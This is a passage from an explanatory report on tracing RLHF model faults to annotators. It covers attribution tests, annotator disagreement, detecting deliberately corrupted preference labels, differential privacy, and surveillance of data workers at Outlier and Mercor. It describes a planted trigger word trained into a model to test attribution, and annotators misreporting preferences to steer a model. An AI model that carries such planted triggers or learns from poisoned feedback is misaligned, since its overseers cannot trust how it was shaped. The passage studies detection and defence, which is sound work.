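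In simple games and simulated driving and walking tasks, this method matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Dropping records at random did much worse. When used to train a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, the method dropped about half the records in each round and beat ordinary training in roughly a quarter of the time.

Influence scores can improve reinforcement learning, but the harmful records they identified were not people's mistakes. In a small grid game, the worst records were typically those where the training algorithm had misjudged a move, crediting a bad one or penalizing a good one.

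Hu and colleagues tested only PPO, and they based their scores on a simpler training procedure than the one developers normally use. They also acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so nobody can use them to work out how the finished model would have behaved without a given record. An annotator's label is even harder to trace this way, because it shapes the reward model before the first round begins and then affects the scores in every round.

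*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution could find the right rollouts (answers the model writes during training) when the cause was already known. The paper introduced BehaviorTrace, a public set of tests for attribution methods.

Nautiyal first used ten examples to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal then trained the model for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and the algorithm rewards each answer relative to the others. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should identify the answers that received the bonus.

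Those answers very probably caused the behavior. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing them and retraining made the behavior 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

Nautiyal ran a control that ranked the training steps only by the size of their gradients, ignoring the behavior. It found the bonus answers at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate of chance. Standard gradient methods, including a version of TracIn, also found them at more than four times the rate of chance, but the control matched or beat the best attribution method in two of the three runs.

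The reason is that under GRPO, the model learns nothing from the answers to a prompt when they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. The methods found the steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps they did no better than guessing at which answers had earned the bonus. They could hardly have done better, because they used a single gradient for all the answers in a step.

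Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer and corrected for how fluent the answer was. Three runs with identical settings gave AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the model from the second run wrote a fresh set of answers, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, too close to guessing to count as a success. An investigator who relied on one run could accuse or clear the same source depending on which answers the model happened to write.

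The gradient of the planted word alone was more promising, pointing in the expected direction in all three runs. It is unknown whether this would help with a trait like flattery, which can be spread across a whole answer.

This small study by one researcher used one model, one training algorithm and a planted word that a simple text search would find. The training logs did not include the original answers, so the later tests used newly generated ones. Other methods might do better on other models. But the study had advantages that a client investigating a real complaint would lack, including a concentrated cause and a known correct result. It also involved no human labels.

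### Annotators who disagree, and annotators with no opinion

The base-rate example assumed that an annotator either has a bias or does not, but on many questions annotators disagree without any of them being wrong. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, annotators judged whether a model's answers were harmful or safe. Their agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they rated the prompts, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability, so an annotator whose ratings differ from the others' may be the one who knows most about the subject.

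*PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people of how harmful 150 prompts were. The raters' education and past experience of toxicity helped explain who disagreed with whom and about what, so the choice of people for the validation set would again determine which workers' labels look harmful.

Some ratings don't reflect a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers. One annotator had scored an identical reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

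The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as ratings with no real preference behind them, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, and only 4 as suggesting confusion about the task. These classifications are interpretations, but ordinary carelessness does not seem to explain most of the cases.

Raters' scores also varied with a prompt's wording. Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and in 17% of the comparisons a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. An influence score for either rating would partly measure the effect of the wording.

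The best-known figure from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, they split the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both tests and overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Drawing from a randomly chosen half would probably flip some borderline verdicts too.

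The measure of inconsistency is also a poor basis for judging a person. It compares how much someone's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both harmless and harmful prompts, so a careful rater who scores a mild privacy request differently from a dangerous one will also vary within the theme.

The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A client that removed the other half would adopt a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without realizing it.

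Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously among annotators, with no separate group of bad ones. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. For this kind of fault, there may be no group like the 20 biased annotators to find.

An annotator can be consistent and still be wrong. A self-consistency check gives a worker the same item twice to see whether the answers match. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the client meant "supportive", will pass this check. The instructions are probably to blame for her misunderstanding.

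### What more evidence can fix

Some of these errors become rarer with more data on each worker. If the 1,000 annotators with the same slight preference for flattery each compared 1,000 pairs instead of 100, practically none of them would reach 65% by luck and be wrongly suspected.

Repeating a test helps in the same way. If the vendor tests the 65 flagged annotators again on new work, it can expect to flag 13 of the 16 biased ones and two or three of the 49 others. The share of flagged annotators who are not biased falls from 75% to 16%. A third test would bring it to about 1%, but would leave only half of the 20 biased annotators flagged.

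These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, which is often untrue. An annotator whose score is bad because she handles all the medical questions will get another bad score next month for the same reason. Using different kinds of evidence is safer than repeating the same calculation.

Human review is a different kind of check, but its fairness depends on which labels the reviewers see. Going by Min and colleagues' results, reviewers who see only flagged labels may find nearly half of them wrong, even if the annotator is no worse than other annotators. A random sample of her work is fairer. In 30 random labels, an ordinary annotator with a 13% error rate would have about 4 wrong, and one with a 40% error rate would have about 12.

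Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items to measure consistency, and requiring human review before excluding anyone. They estimate the repeats would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project.

More evidence about one worker will not help when the cause lies in the AI-written data or is spread across all the workers. Nor will it settle a disagreement about values. If a worker sees harm where the client does not, a thousand of that worker's labels will show only that the two disagree.

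### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a client needs depends on what happens to the worker if the client is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest basing the threshold for inconsistency in ratings on how large a difference would change what the model learns.

A flag and a quick review by a person are enough to justify asking an annotator about some of her labels. In the base-rate example, 49 people would get an unnecessary question, and answering it would take each of them a few minutes, which the vendor can pay for. But the flag must have no other effect, because reducing someone's access to tasks is already a penalty.

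A client can justify removing a worker's labels from the training data if the model is better without them, even if the worker is not at fault. The client can check this by retraining without those labels and comparing the result with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen labels. It should repeat the comparison over several runs, since BehaviorTrace gave different results with identical settings. It should also test other behaviors, because labels that hurt the model on one kind of text may help it on another, and check whose views would disappear from the data. The worker should keep her pay because she still did the job.

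Dismissal needs far stronger evidence. To keep mistaken dismissals to at most 5% of the total, a test that catches 80% of the biased annotators in the example can wrongly flag only about one in 1,200 of the others, instead of one in 20. Influence scores have not come close to that accuracy. They can justify opening an investigation, but they should not count as proof.

The proof would have to come from the work itself. Reviewers who do not know the annotator's score could reread a random sample of her labels and compare them with her colleagues' labels on the same tasks, under the instructions that applied at the time. Dismissal would be justified if they found clear errors well above the usual rate and the errors continued after she received feedback. The vendor would also need to rule out that someone else had used her account, and to hear her explanation. If the client suspects sabotage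 and cannot wait, it can protect the model by keeping her labels out of training during the review.

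## What oversight gains from knowing who labeled what, and how little identity it needs

A record of who labeled what can help a client find and fix problems, even if influence scores are too weak to justify dismissing anyone. A client might store only the example, meaning the prompt, the answers and the label. It might also store something shared by a group of workers, such as their team or the version of the instructions they followed. A pseudonymous worker ID reveals more, because it links all of one person's labels, and a real name reveals the most. A client should keep a more revealing record only for a purpose that a less revealing one cannot serve.

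### Repairing a model after an incident

When a model turns out to be unsafe, the urgent task is to fix it, and the examples alone are often enough to do that. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied seven preference datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website whose visitors compare chatbot answers. For each pair of answers, the researchers converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network broke these differences down into 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

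On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the clearest cases, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the voter chose the other. A reward model trained on the votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right on a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. Without knowing anything about the voters, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. Voters' names would probably have helped little, since such a large effect suggests that the preference against refusals was widespread.

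In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found another way to spot doubtful examples. They examined 160,800 pairs of answers from the Anthropic-HH dataset and a reward model trained partly on them. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model scored the answer the annotator had rejected higher than the one the annotator had chosen. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. It agreed with the annotator on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the annotator both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. Those last pairs are a good place to start rereading, though two AI models can make the same mistake.

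An engineer who finds ten bad labels may want to check all the other labels from the same worker, including those that no method flagged. This check requires a worker ID, and it matters most when the worker mislabeled data on purpose.

### Finding deliberately corrupted feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that annotators who care how a model behaves may misreport their preferences to steer it. Such misreporting is the strongest case for linking labels to workers, because a single dishonest label looks much like an honest opinion.

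Suppose honest annotators, comparing equally good answers, choose the one that favors a certain company half the time, while a saboteur chooses it 70% of the time. For any single comparison, a saboteur is only 1.4 times as likely as an honest annotator to favor the company. But a saboteur is about 3,700 times as likely to favor it in 70 out of 100 comparisons. If one annotator in 1,000 is a saboteur, a worker ID with that record has a 79% chance of belonging to one. Without worker IDs, the same 100 labels would be scattered through the dataset and no one could see the pattern.

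The calculation assumes that honest annotators have no leanings of their own. Someone who sincerely likes the company would leave the same pattern, so the record cannot establish a motive.

A pseudonymous ID is enough to remove a worker's suspect labels and suspend the account, as long as each person can hold only one ID. The vendor can check identities itself and assure the client that each ID belongs to a different person. A real name is needed only to take legal action or to stop a proven saboteur from returning under a new account, and even then the client may not need to see it.

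Developers can also limit sabotage without identifying anyone. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a training method intended to withstand misreporting by labelers without paying them to be honest. Worker-level differential privacy, explained below, limits how much any one person's labels can change the model.

### Finding careless or machine-written work

Some workers paid to write answers have a chatbot write them instead. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written responses from crowdworkers, and 44% had noticed the use of language models in their data. That figure counts researchers who noticed any such use, so it is a poor guide to the share of responses that a model wrote. The most common warning signs were a distinctive writing style and unusually fast completion.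 A client can check a single example for both signs without the worker's code or the time of day, as long as the example is stored with the number of minutes it took.

A preference label contains no writing to inspect, so detecting carelessness usually requires several labels from the same person. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does this for chatbot users by showing them answers from two models, one stronger than the other. People who read the answers should choose the stronger model's more than half the time, while people who click without reading will choose each about equally often. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices and trains only on labels from attentive users. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's style will therefore look inattentive.

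Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a different comparison, for cases where several annotators have judged the same pairs. They assume that each pair has an unknown true preference, which is the first answer, the second or a tie. They then estimate how often each annotator gives each label when each of the three is true. Since the true preferences and the annotators' error rates depend on each other, the method estimates the true preferences from the labels, uses them to update each annotator's error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

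Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. On a new pair, the first prefers answer B and the others prefer A. Ignoring ties, the first annotator's label multiplies the odds that B is better by 9, and the other two labels together multiply the odds that A is better by 2.25. B therefore has an 80% chance of being the better answer, although a majority vote would have chosen A.

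Huang and colleagues also give less weight in training to pairs on which the reliable annotators disagree, whereas the standard method treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. All of this requires only a code that shows which labels came from the same person.

The method's drawback is that it measures reliability by agreement. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary that does not imply one correct answer, but an annotator who notices harm that the others miss will still look unreliable and lose influence over later pairs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends reducing noise through good labeling practice and treating the remaining disagreement as useful information.

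### Finding a bias that a whole team shares

Comparing annotators with each other cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause such mistakes. They hypothesize that annotators under prolonged stress might come to prefer answers that offer quick, intense emotional validation. If a whole team works under the same pressure, their preferences would shift together, and more labels from that team would not correct the shift.

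The paper proposes tests of this idea but reports no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who review harmful content, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The two groups may overlap, since vendors may move workers between these tasks.

Shared errors make the average of many labels less precise, whatever causes them. If 1,000 annotators label the same pair and their errors have a correlation of 0.05, their average is about as precise as that of 20 independent annotators. Adding another thousand people would barely help. The client would learn more from a second team working under different conditions.

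To find a shared bias, a client needs to know which team produced each label, in which week and under which version of the instructions. The client could then give two teams the same pairs of answers to compare. If one team prefers flattering answers more often, the client could swap the teams' instructions and see whether the difference reverses. If it does, the instructions are at fault, and the client can correct them without learning anything about individual workers.

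Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets usually lack information on workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing material. Recording all of this for each worker would be intrusive, but weekly team averages would be enough for a first test.

### Seeing whose views a model reflects

Some public datasets record which annotator made each choice, so researchers can study whose preferences go into a model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced the largest, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They compared it with Anthropic-HH and PRISM, the dataset of chatbot scores that Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistency.

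| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Links labels to annotators? | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Even a count of annotators is useful. Anthropic-HH reflects the judgments of only 115 people, who made about 1,470 comparisons each on average. Its public version does not link labels to annotators, so outsiders cannot calculate scores for individual workers or tell whether a few people account for a pattern. The last column also matters, because methods like Huang and colleagues' require several opinions on the same pair.

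Publishers can add this information later. HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, originally included only average scores, but an update added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

Ghafouri and colleagues used the annotator IDs in PRISM to find 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed for this test.

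Movva and colleagues used the annotator IDs in Community Alignment to study which preferences vary most from person to person. Answers written in paragraphs were much less popular overall than answers with bullet points, but 18% of annotators preferred them, which an average over all the labels would have hidden. When the researchers used up to 16 of an annotator's conversations to learn their formatting preferences, they predicted that annotator's other choices slightly better. Their method can leave out political preferences, so a model can learn how someone likes answers formatted without learning to flatter their opinions.

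Answering broader questions about representation requires only group labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, some of which reflected contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. They then placed 21 language models' English answers on the same scales. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

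Identifying the annotators would not have fixed this, because the answers they had to choose from were too similar. When a typical model answered a prompt four times, it included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together with different values, the figure rose to 60%. If a point of view is missing from a model's answers, its annotators may never have had the chance to choose it.

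### Crediting good work

Linking a worker's labels to one another can also help her. In the example of the three annotators, a vendor that graded people against the majority would mark the most accurate one wrong, even though her other labels show that she was probably right. A vendor could use the record of her labels to offer her harder or better-paid work, and she could use it to dispute a bad score.

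The client would only have to report that reviewers had checked the labels under a certain code and found them good, because the vendor already knows whom to pay. But a good record under a code means little to the worker's next employer, so the vendor could give her a certificate and let her decide whether to attach her name to it.

### The least revealing record for each use

| Use | Least identifying record | When a client might need more |
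|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known fault | The example alone | A worker ID, if many of the bad examples seem to share a source |
| Finding machine-written answers | The example, with minutes taken | A worker ID, to ask about a repeated pattern |
| Finding careless labels | A worker ID used for one project only | A name is unnecessary |
| Finding deliberate corruption | A worker ID, with one ID per person | A name held by the vendor, to prevent a return or take legal action |
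| Finding a shared bias | A group label for team, week and instructions | A worker ID, to check whether a few people are driving the average |
| Seeing whose views a model reflects | A group label | A worker ID, to study differences within a group |
| Crediting good work | A worker ID | A name, if the worker wants public credit |

A worker ID has several legitimate uses, and the client itself does not routinely need the worker's name for any of them. But the ID also makes surveillance possible, so the safeguards around it matter.

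### Keeping codes and names apart

One safeguard is to divide the information among three parties. The vendor keeps the names and payment details, the client receives labels under codes, and a separate party, such as an auditor, holds the key that connects them. The auditor can pass the client's questions on to a worker without revealing who she is. It would disclose her identity only for reasons agreed in advance, such as strong evidence of sabotage.

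The codes should be random. If a vendor computes them from email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses and the formula can compute the same codes and look for matches. A new code for each project would also prevent a client from building a profile of a worker over several years.

Identifying workers by code instead of name protects them better from the client than from the vendor, whose platform assigns the tasks and can usually see who did them. A code also doesn't protect workers from punishment. A client can tell a vendor to remove worker 4417 from a project, and she will lose the income even if nobody at the client learns her name. Preventing that requires giving workers the right to be notified and to appeal.

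If a client needs only group results, the party that holds the worker IDs can report averages and withhold them for small groups. Even with a minimum group size of 20, a client may be able to work out one worker's score by comparing two reports. Suppose a team of 20 has an average error score of 0.50. One worker then moves to another team, a newcomer whose score is known to be 0.40 replaces her, and the average falls to 0.476. A client that knows who moved can calculate that her score was 0.88. Keeping the groups fixed or adding a little random noise to each average makes this harder.

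Deletion dates limit how long anyone can misuse the link. A vendor could destroy the key once the period for pay disputes and appeals has ended, and the client could later replace worker IDs with group labels. After that, nobody could trace a newly discovered fault to a person, and a worker could no longer prove which labels were hers. The client would also have to remove the IDs from backups and any stored gradients, because otherwise it could still rescore every worker within minutes.

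Even without the key, someone may eventually work out who is behind a code. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. If a dataset publishes many explanations under one code, a reader who knows the annotator's writing may recognize her. Timestamps can reveal her time zone, when she sleeps and which days she took off, and a manager could match those days to a leave calendar.

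Demographic details narrow the search further. Suppose a dataset with 3,603 annotators records five countries, six age bands, two genders and five ethnic groups. That makes 300 combinations with an average of 12 people in each, but the rarest may contain only one person. Publishers can round times to the nearest week, merge small categories and release written explanations without worker codes. Each of these steps removes useful information. Writing style and timing, for example, can identify a worker, but they are also the main signs of machine-written work.

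### Limiting what any one worker can change

Worker-level differential privacy takes a different approach by changing the training itself. It adds enough randomness that the finished model would be almost as likely to turn out the same way without any one worker's labels. In its simplest form, the requirement is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, $D$ is the full set of labels, and $D'$ is the same set without one worker's labels. $O$ is any outcome, such as a model that flatters its users. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) puts a tighter limit on how much any one worker's labels can change the probability of an outcome.

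The same inequality limits both sabotage and tracing. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of developing a dangerous fault without a certain worker's labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whatever labels she submits can raise that chance to at most 1.1%. If the fault appears, an investigator cannot show that she probably caused it, because at least 90% of its probability would have been there without her labels.

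| $\varepsilon$ | Highest chance of the fault with her labels, if it is 1% without them | Smallest share of the fault's probability that would remain without her labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 37% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 0.03% |

These are worst cases, and most workers would have far less effect. The guarantee weakens when workers act together, because ten with the same plan have a combined limit of $10\varepsilon$. It also covers only what someone can learn from the finished model, so a client that keeps the original labels can still use them to judge the worker who made them.

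To hide the labels from the client as well, a vendor could flip some of them at random before passing them on. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for people who label a lot. A worker's labels have to share her total $\varepsilon$, so with 50 labels and a total of 3, each label would keep its true value only 51.5% of the time, which is close to random.

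Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose adding the randomness during training instead. At each step, their method averages the gradients from each worker's labels separately, so that someone with many labels does not automatically have more influence. It checks whether most workers' averages lie close together, drops the outliers, averages the rest and adds random noise. Their guarantee differs slightly from the inequality above, because it compares results when one worker's labels change and allows a tiny extra probability of failure.

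They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 workers. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained model with those from the same model before preference training. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the trained version of a two-billion-parameter model won 39% of the comparisons, so the feedback had made it worse. With $\varepsilon = 8$, it won 63%.

The setting that produced a useful model therefore gave almost no formal protection against a worst-case worker. Spreading the work among more people would help a client get both privacy and accuracy. According to the paper's theory, the unavoidable error from the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of workers, but only with the square root of the number of labels from each.

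At each step, the method drops outliers by excluding any worker whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half of the others. This could remove a saboteur, but it could also remove an annotator who is right when most of the others are wrong.

The guarantee also covers only the labels and treats prompts and answers as public. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that protecting annotators' feedback does not stop the prompts and answers from leaking. The guarantee therefore leaves out people like Katya, who mainly contribute writing. Protecting them would mean extending the guarantee to every question, answer and checklist they produce.

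## Recording who did the work: identity checks, activity logs and session tracking

To link a label to a worker, a vendor needs to know which account submitted it and who was using the account at the time, but vendors collect much more. The best-documented example is Outlier, because its owner, Scale AI, publishes its privacy policies and researchers have examined the data that workers' browsers send.

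### One task, from sign-up to delivery

Suppose an annotator in France joins Outlier. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect her name, address, phone number, education and work experience when she registers. If she signs in through Google or Facebook, the company also gets her age range. In some cases it asks for government ID and proof of her location.

Scale AI or Persona, the identity verification firm it uses, may collect selfies, video and voice recordings from a worker and measure her face. They can repeat this at regular intervals for as long as she uses the platform. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) did not mention measuring faces. Either the checks have expanded or the company now describes them more fully.

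Once a worker opens a comparison task, the platform can record that her account took it, when she completed it, which answer she chose and any explanation she wrote. Her browser also reveals identifiers for her device and her IP address, which shows roughly where she is. The time she takes can affect her pay. Outlier workers told researchers that tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes and that the platform halved the pay of anyone who took longer, according to IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026).

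Some projects also record her screen. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an Outlier notice from August 2026 about software that takes an image of the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. A 20-minute comparison would produce one preference label and about 20 images, which might show her other browser tabs, private notifications or information about other people. According to the notice, the software cannot use her webcam or microphone, or capture keystrokes that do not appear on the screen.

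Scale AI says it deletes ordinary images after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation, and keeps video for 90 days, with some exceptions. A client may not notice a fault in its model until months after the labeling, and by then the images that might have helped trace it would usually be gone. The company can keep face measurements for up to two years after a worker last used the platform.

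Scale AI's policy allows the company to give clients an annotator's name, location, résumé details and platform activity along with the finished label. The stated purposes are to match workers with projects and to show clients that the company has confirmed workers' identities. The policy does not guarantee that clients see only a pseudonymous worker ID, but it also does not show how often they receive names.

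### The complaints against Outlier

*Surveillance at scale*, a report published on 15 October 2026, draws on 35 interviews with European workers. Its publishers are DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical investigations to support union action. The workers often had to share biometric data, such as face scans, according to *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026). IrpiMedia reports that most of them had university degrees and that their pay averaged about €1,200 a month, 30% below the cost of living.

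The researchers also captured web traffic from 11 workers and studied 94 instruction manuals. Both figures come from an AI-written summary published by Hetzscholdt (2026), *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*. The traffic is better evidence of tracking than the interviews because it does not depend on anyone's memory, but traffic from 11 workers is not enough to establish what happens on every Outlier account.

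Some of the tracking works like session replay, which website owners normally use to see where visitors get stuck. Session replay software saves the layout of a page, then logs each change, cursor movement and key press with its time. Playing the log back in order recreates the session without a screen recording. DiPLab found that the tracking data from Outlier could produce a video of an entire work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Such a replay might show an annotator choosing the critical answer about the café, hesitating and then switching to the flattering one.

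On 27 October, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. DiPLab, Reversing.Works and the French association Intérêt à Agir supported them. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each complaint concerns one worker, whom noyb represents under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 77 allows workers to complain to the authority in the country where they live and work. If Scale AI had its main European office in the EU, a single authority would take the lead. According to the complaints, it has no such office, so the four authorities could reach different decisions.

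The complaints object first to trackers, pieces of code that send information about a visitor to other companies. Reuters reported up to 19 trackers, while IrpiMedia puts the DiPLab report's figure at 16. On 22 May 2026, a Dutch worker's browser contacted seven services, including Google, LinkedIn and the analytics company Fullstory, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input, and that the browser sent requests every few seconds.

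The allegations also involve trackers from TikTok and Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook, also owns 49% of Scale AI and is one of its clients. Data about individual workers could therefore in principle reach a client through an advertising tracker, even if the vendor delivered the labels with codes in place of workers' names. There is no public evidence that Meta has used the data this way.

Captured traffic can show which companies a worker's browser contacted and often what it sent them, but not what those companies did with the data. It also may not show whether the worker had accepted cookies. A regulator would need Scale AI's own records to settle these points. IrpiMedia also reports that worker data goes to AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, both companies are on Persona's list of subcontractors, but Persona does not use every subcontractor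 for every service, so the list alone does not prove that either company received an Outlier worker's documents.

The second objection is to Persona's identity checks, which require workers to submit ID documents and a video of their face. The complaints allege that the checks are invasive, are repeated without explanation and break EU rules on biometric data. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person, and an ordinary business interest does not justify using it. Yet Scale AI's 2025 policy gives its legitimate interest in reducing fraud as the legal basis for identity checks. The policy also offers an alternative to Persona's check "under certain circumstances", so a regulator would have to find out whether these workers had a real choice.

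In its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona promises to delete a person's facial geometry data once an identity check is complete. That promise covers cases where Persona itself decides how to use the data, which may not include the checks it runs for Outlier.

The third objection should be the easiest to verify. According to the complaints, Outlier never answered four workers who requested their personal data between December 2025 and May 2026. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, which it can extend by two more. If the allegation is true, all four requests were well past the deadline when noyb filed. A worker without a copy of her data cannot see or correct the records that a vendor might use to blame her for a bad label.

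Scale AI rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. On projects that record the screen, contributors turn on the recording themselves. According to Popular AI, the company also denies selling contributors' personal data or using it to train clients' models.

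The policies support part of this reply, since they disclose face checks, cookies and the sharing of personal data with advertising networks. Consent is a weaker defense because, according to the notice on screen monitoring, Scale AI relies on its legitimate interests rather than consent as the legal basis for this tool under the GDPR. Workers can refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they cannot do paid sessions on the projects that require it.

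The notice also warns that automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. If software checked every image and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, a full-time worker on monitored projects, with 480 images a day for 240 days a year, would have about a 68% chance of at least one false flag in that year. Scale AI has not published its actual error rate.

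As of early November 2026, no regulator had made a finding on the complaints.

### Time tracking at Mercor

Katya, the former journalist who wrote model answers for Mercor, had to pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. Her story comes from Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article in The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The interviews show how the software affected the work, but not how common each experience is.

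Chris, who used to write for an unscripted television show, told Dzieza that a program called Insightful timed his work to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. Mercor could dock his pay for time the program classed as "unproductive". If he went a few minutes without typing, he received a question about whether he had been working. An annotator carefully reading long instructions may type nothing for several minutes and so appear idle.

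Chris saw colleagues disappear from the project after they admitted to going over the target time. He began turning Insightful off while he read instructions, and when a task took too long, he stopped the clock and finished it without pay. The log then showed that he had met a target he had missed. A manager who relied on it would have underestimated how long the work took and could have set the next target too low.

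Another worker had to find requests that would make a model fail at building analytics dashboards. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off, asked two chatbots how to write a request they could not answer, and had a third make the text sound more human. Companies say they use the software to record hours accurately and stop workers from using AI. In her case, the time pressure encouraged her to use AI, and the software could not detect it while turned off.

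### Why vendors want to know who is working

Vendors have good reasons to check identities. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in a country with lower rates. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch investigated the resulting trade in accounts by joining it under false names.

In one test, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man who called himself Felix offered to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. Felix had a Kenyan phone number but used a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain. The reporter stopped before giving him the last two things he needed, the code sent to the Spanish phone and a photo of the reporter's ID.

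The reporter also tried to buy an account from another seller and paid $100 in two installments. The seller then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. In a separate test, the team advertised for someone to work on a European account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One said the Canadian owner of an account he used gave him 50%. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, but he did not know how it had detected them.

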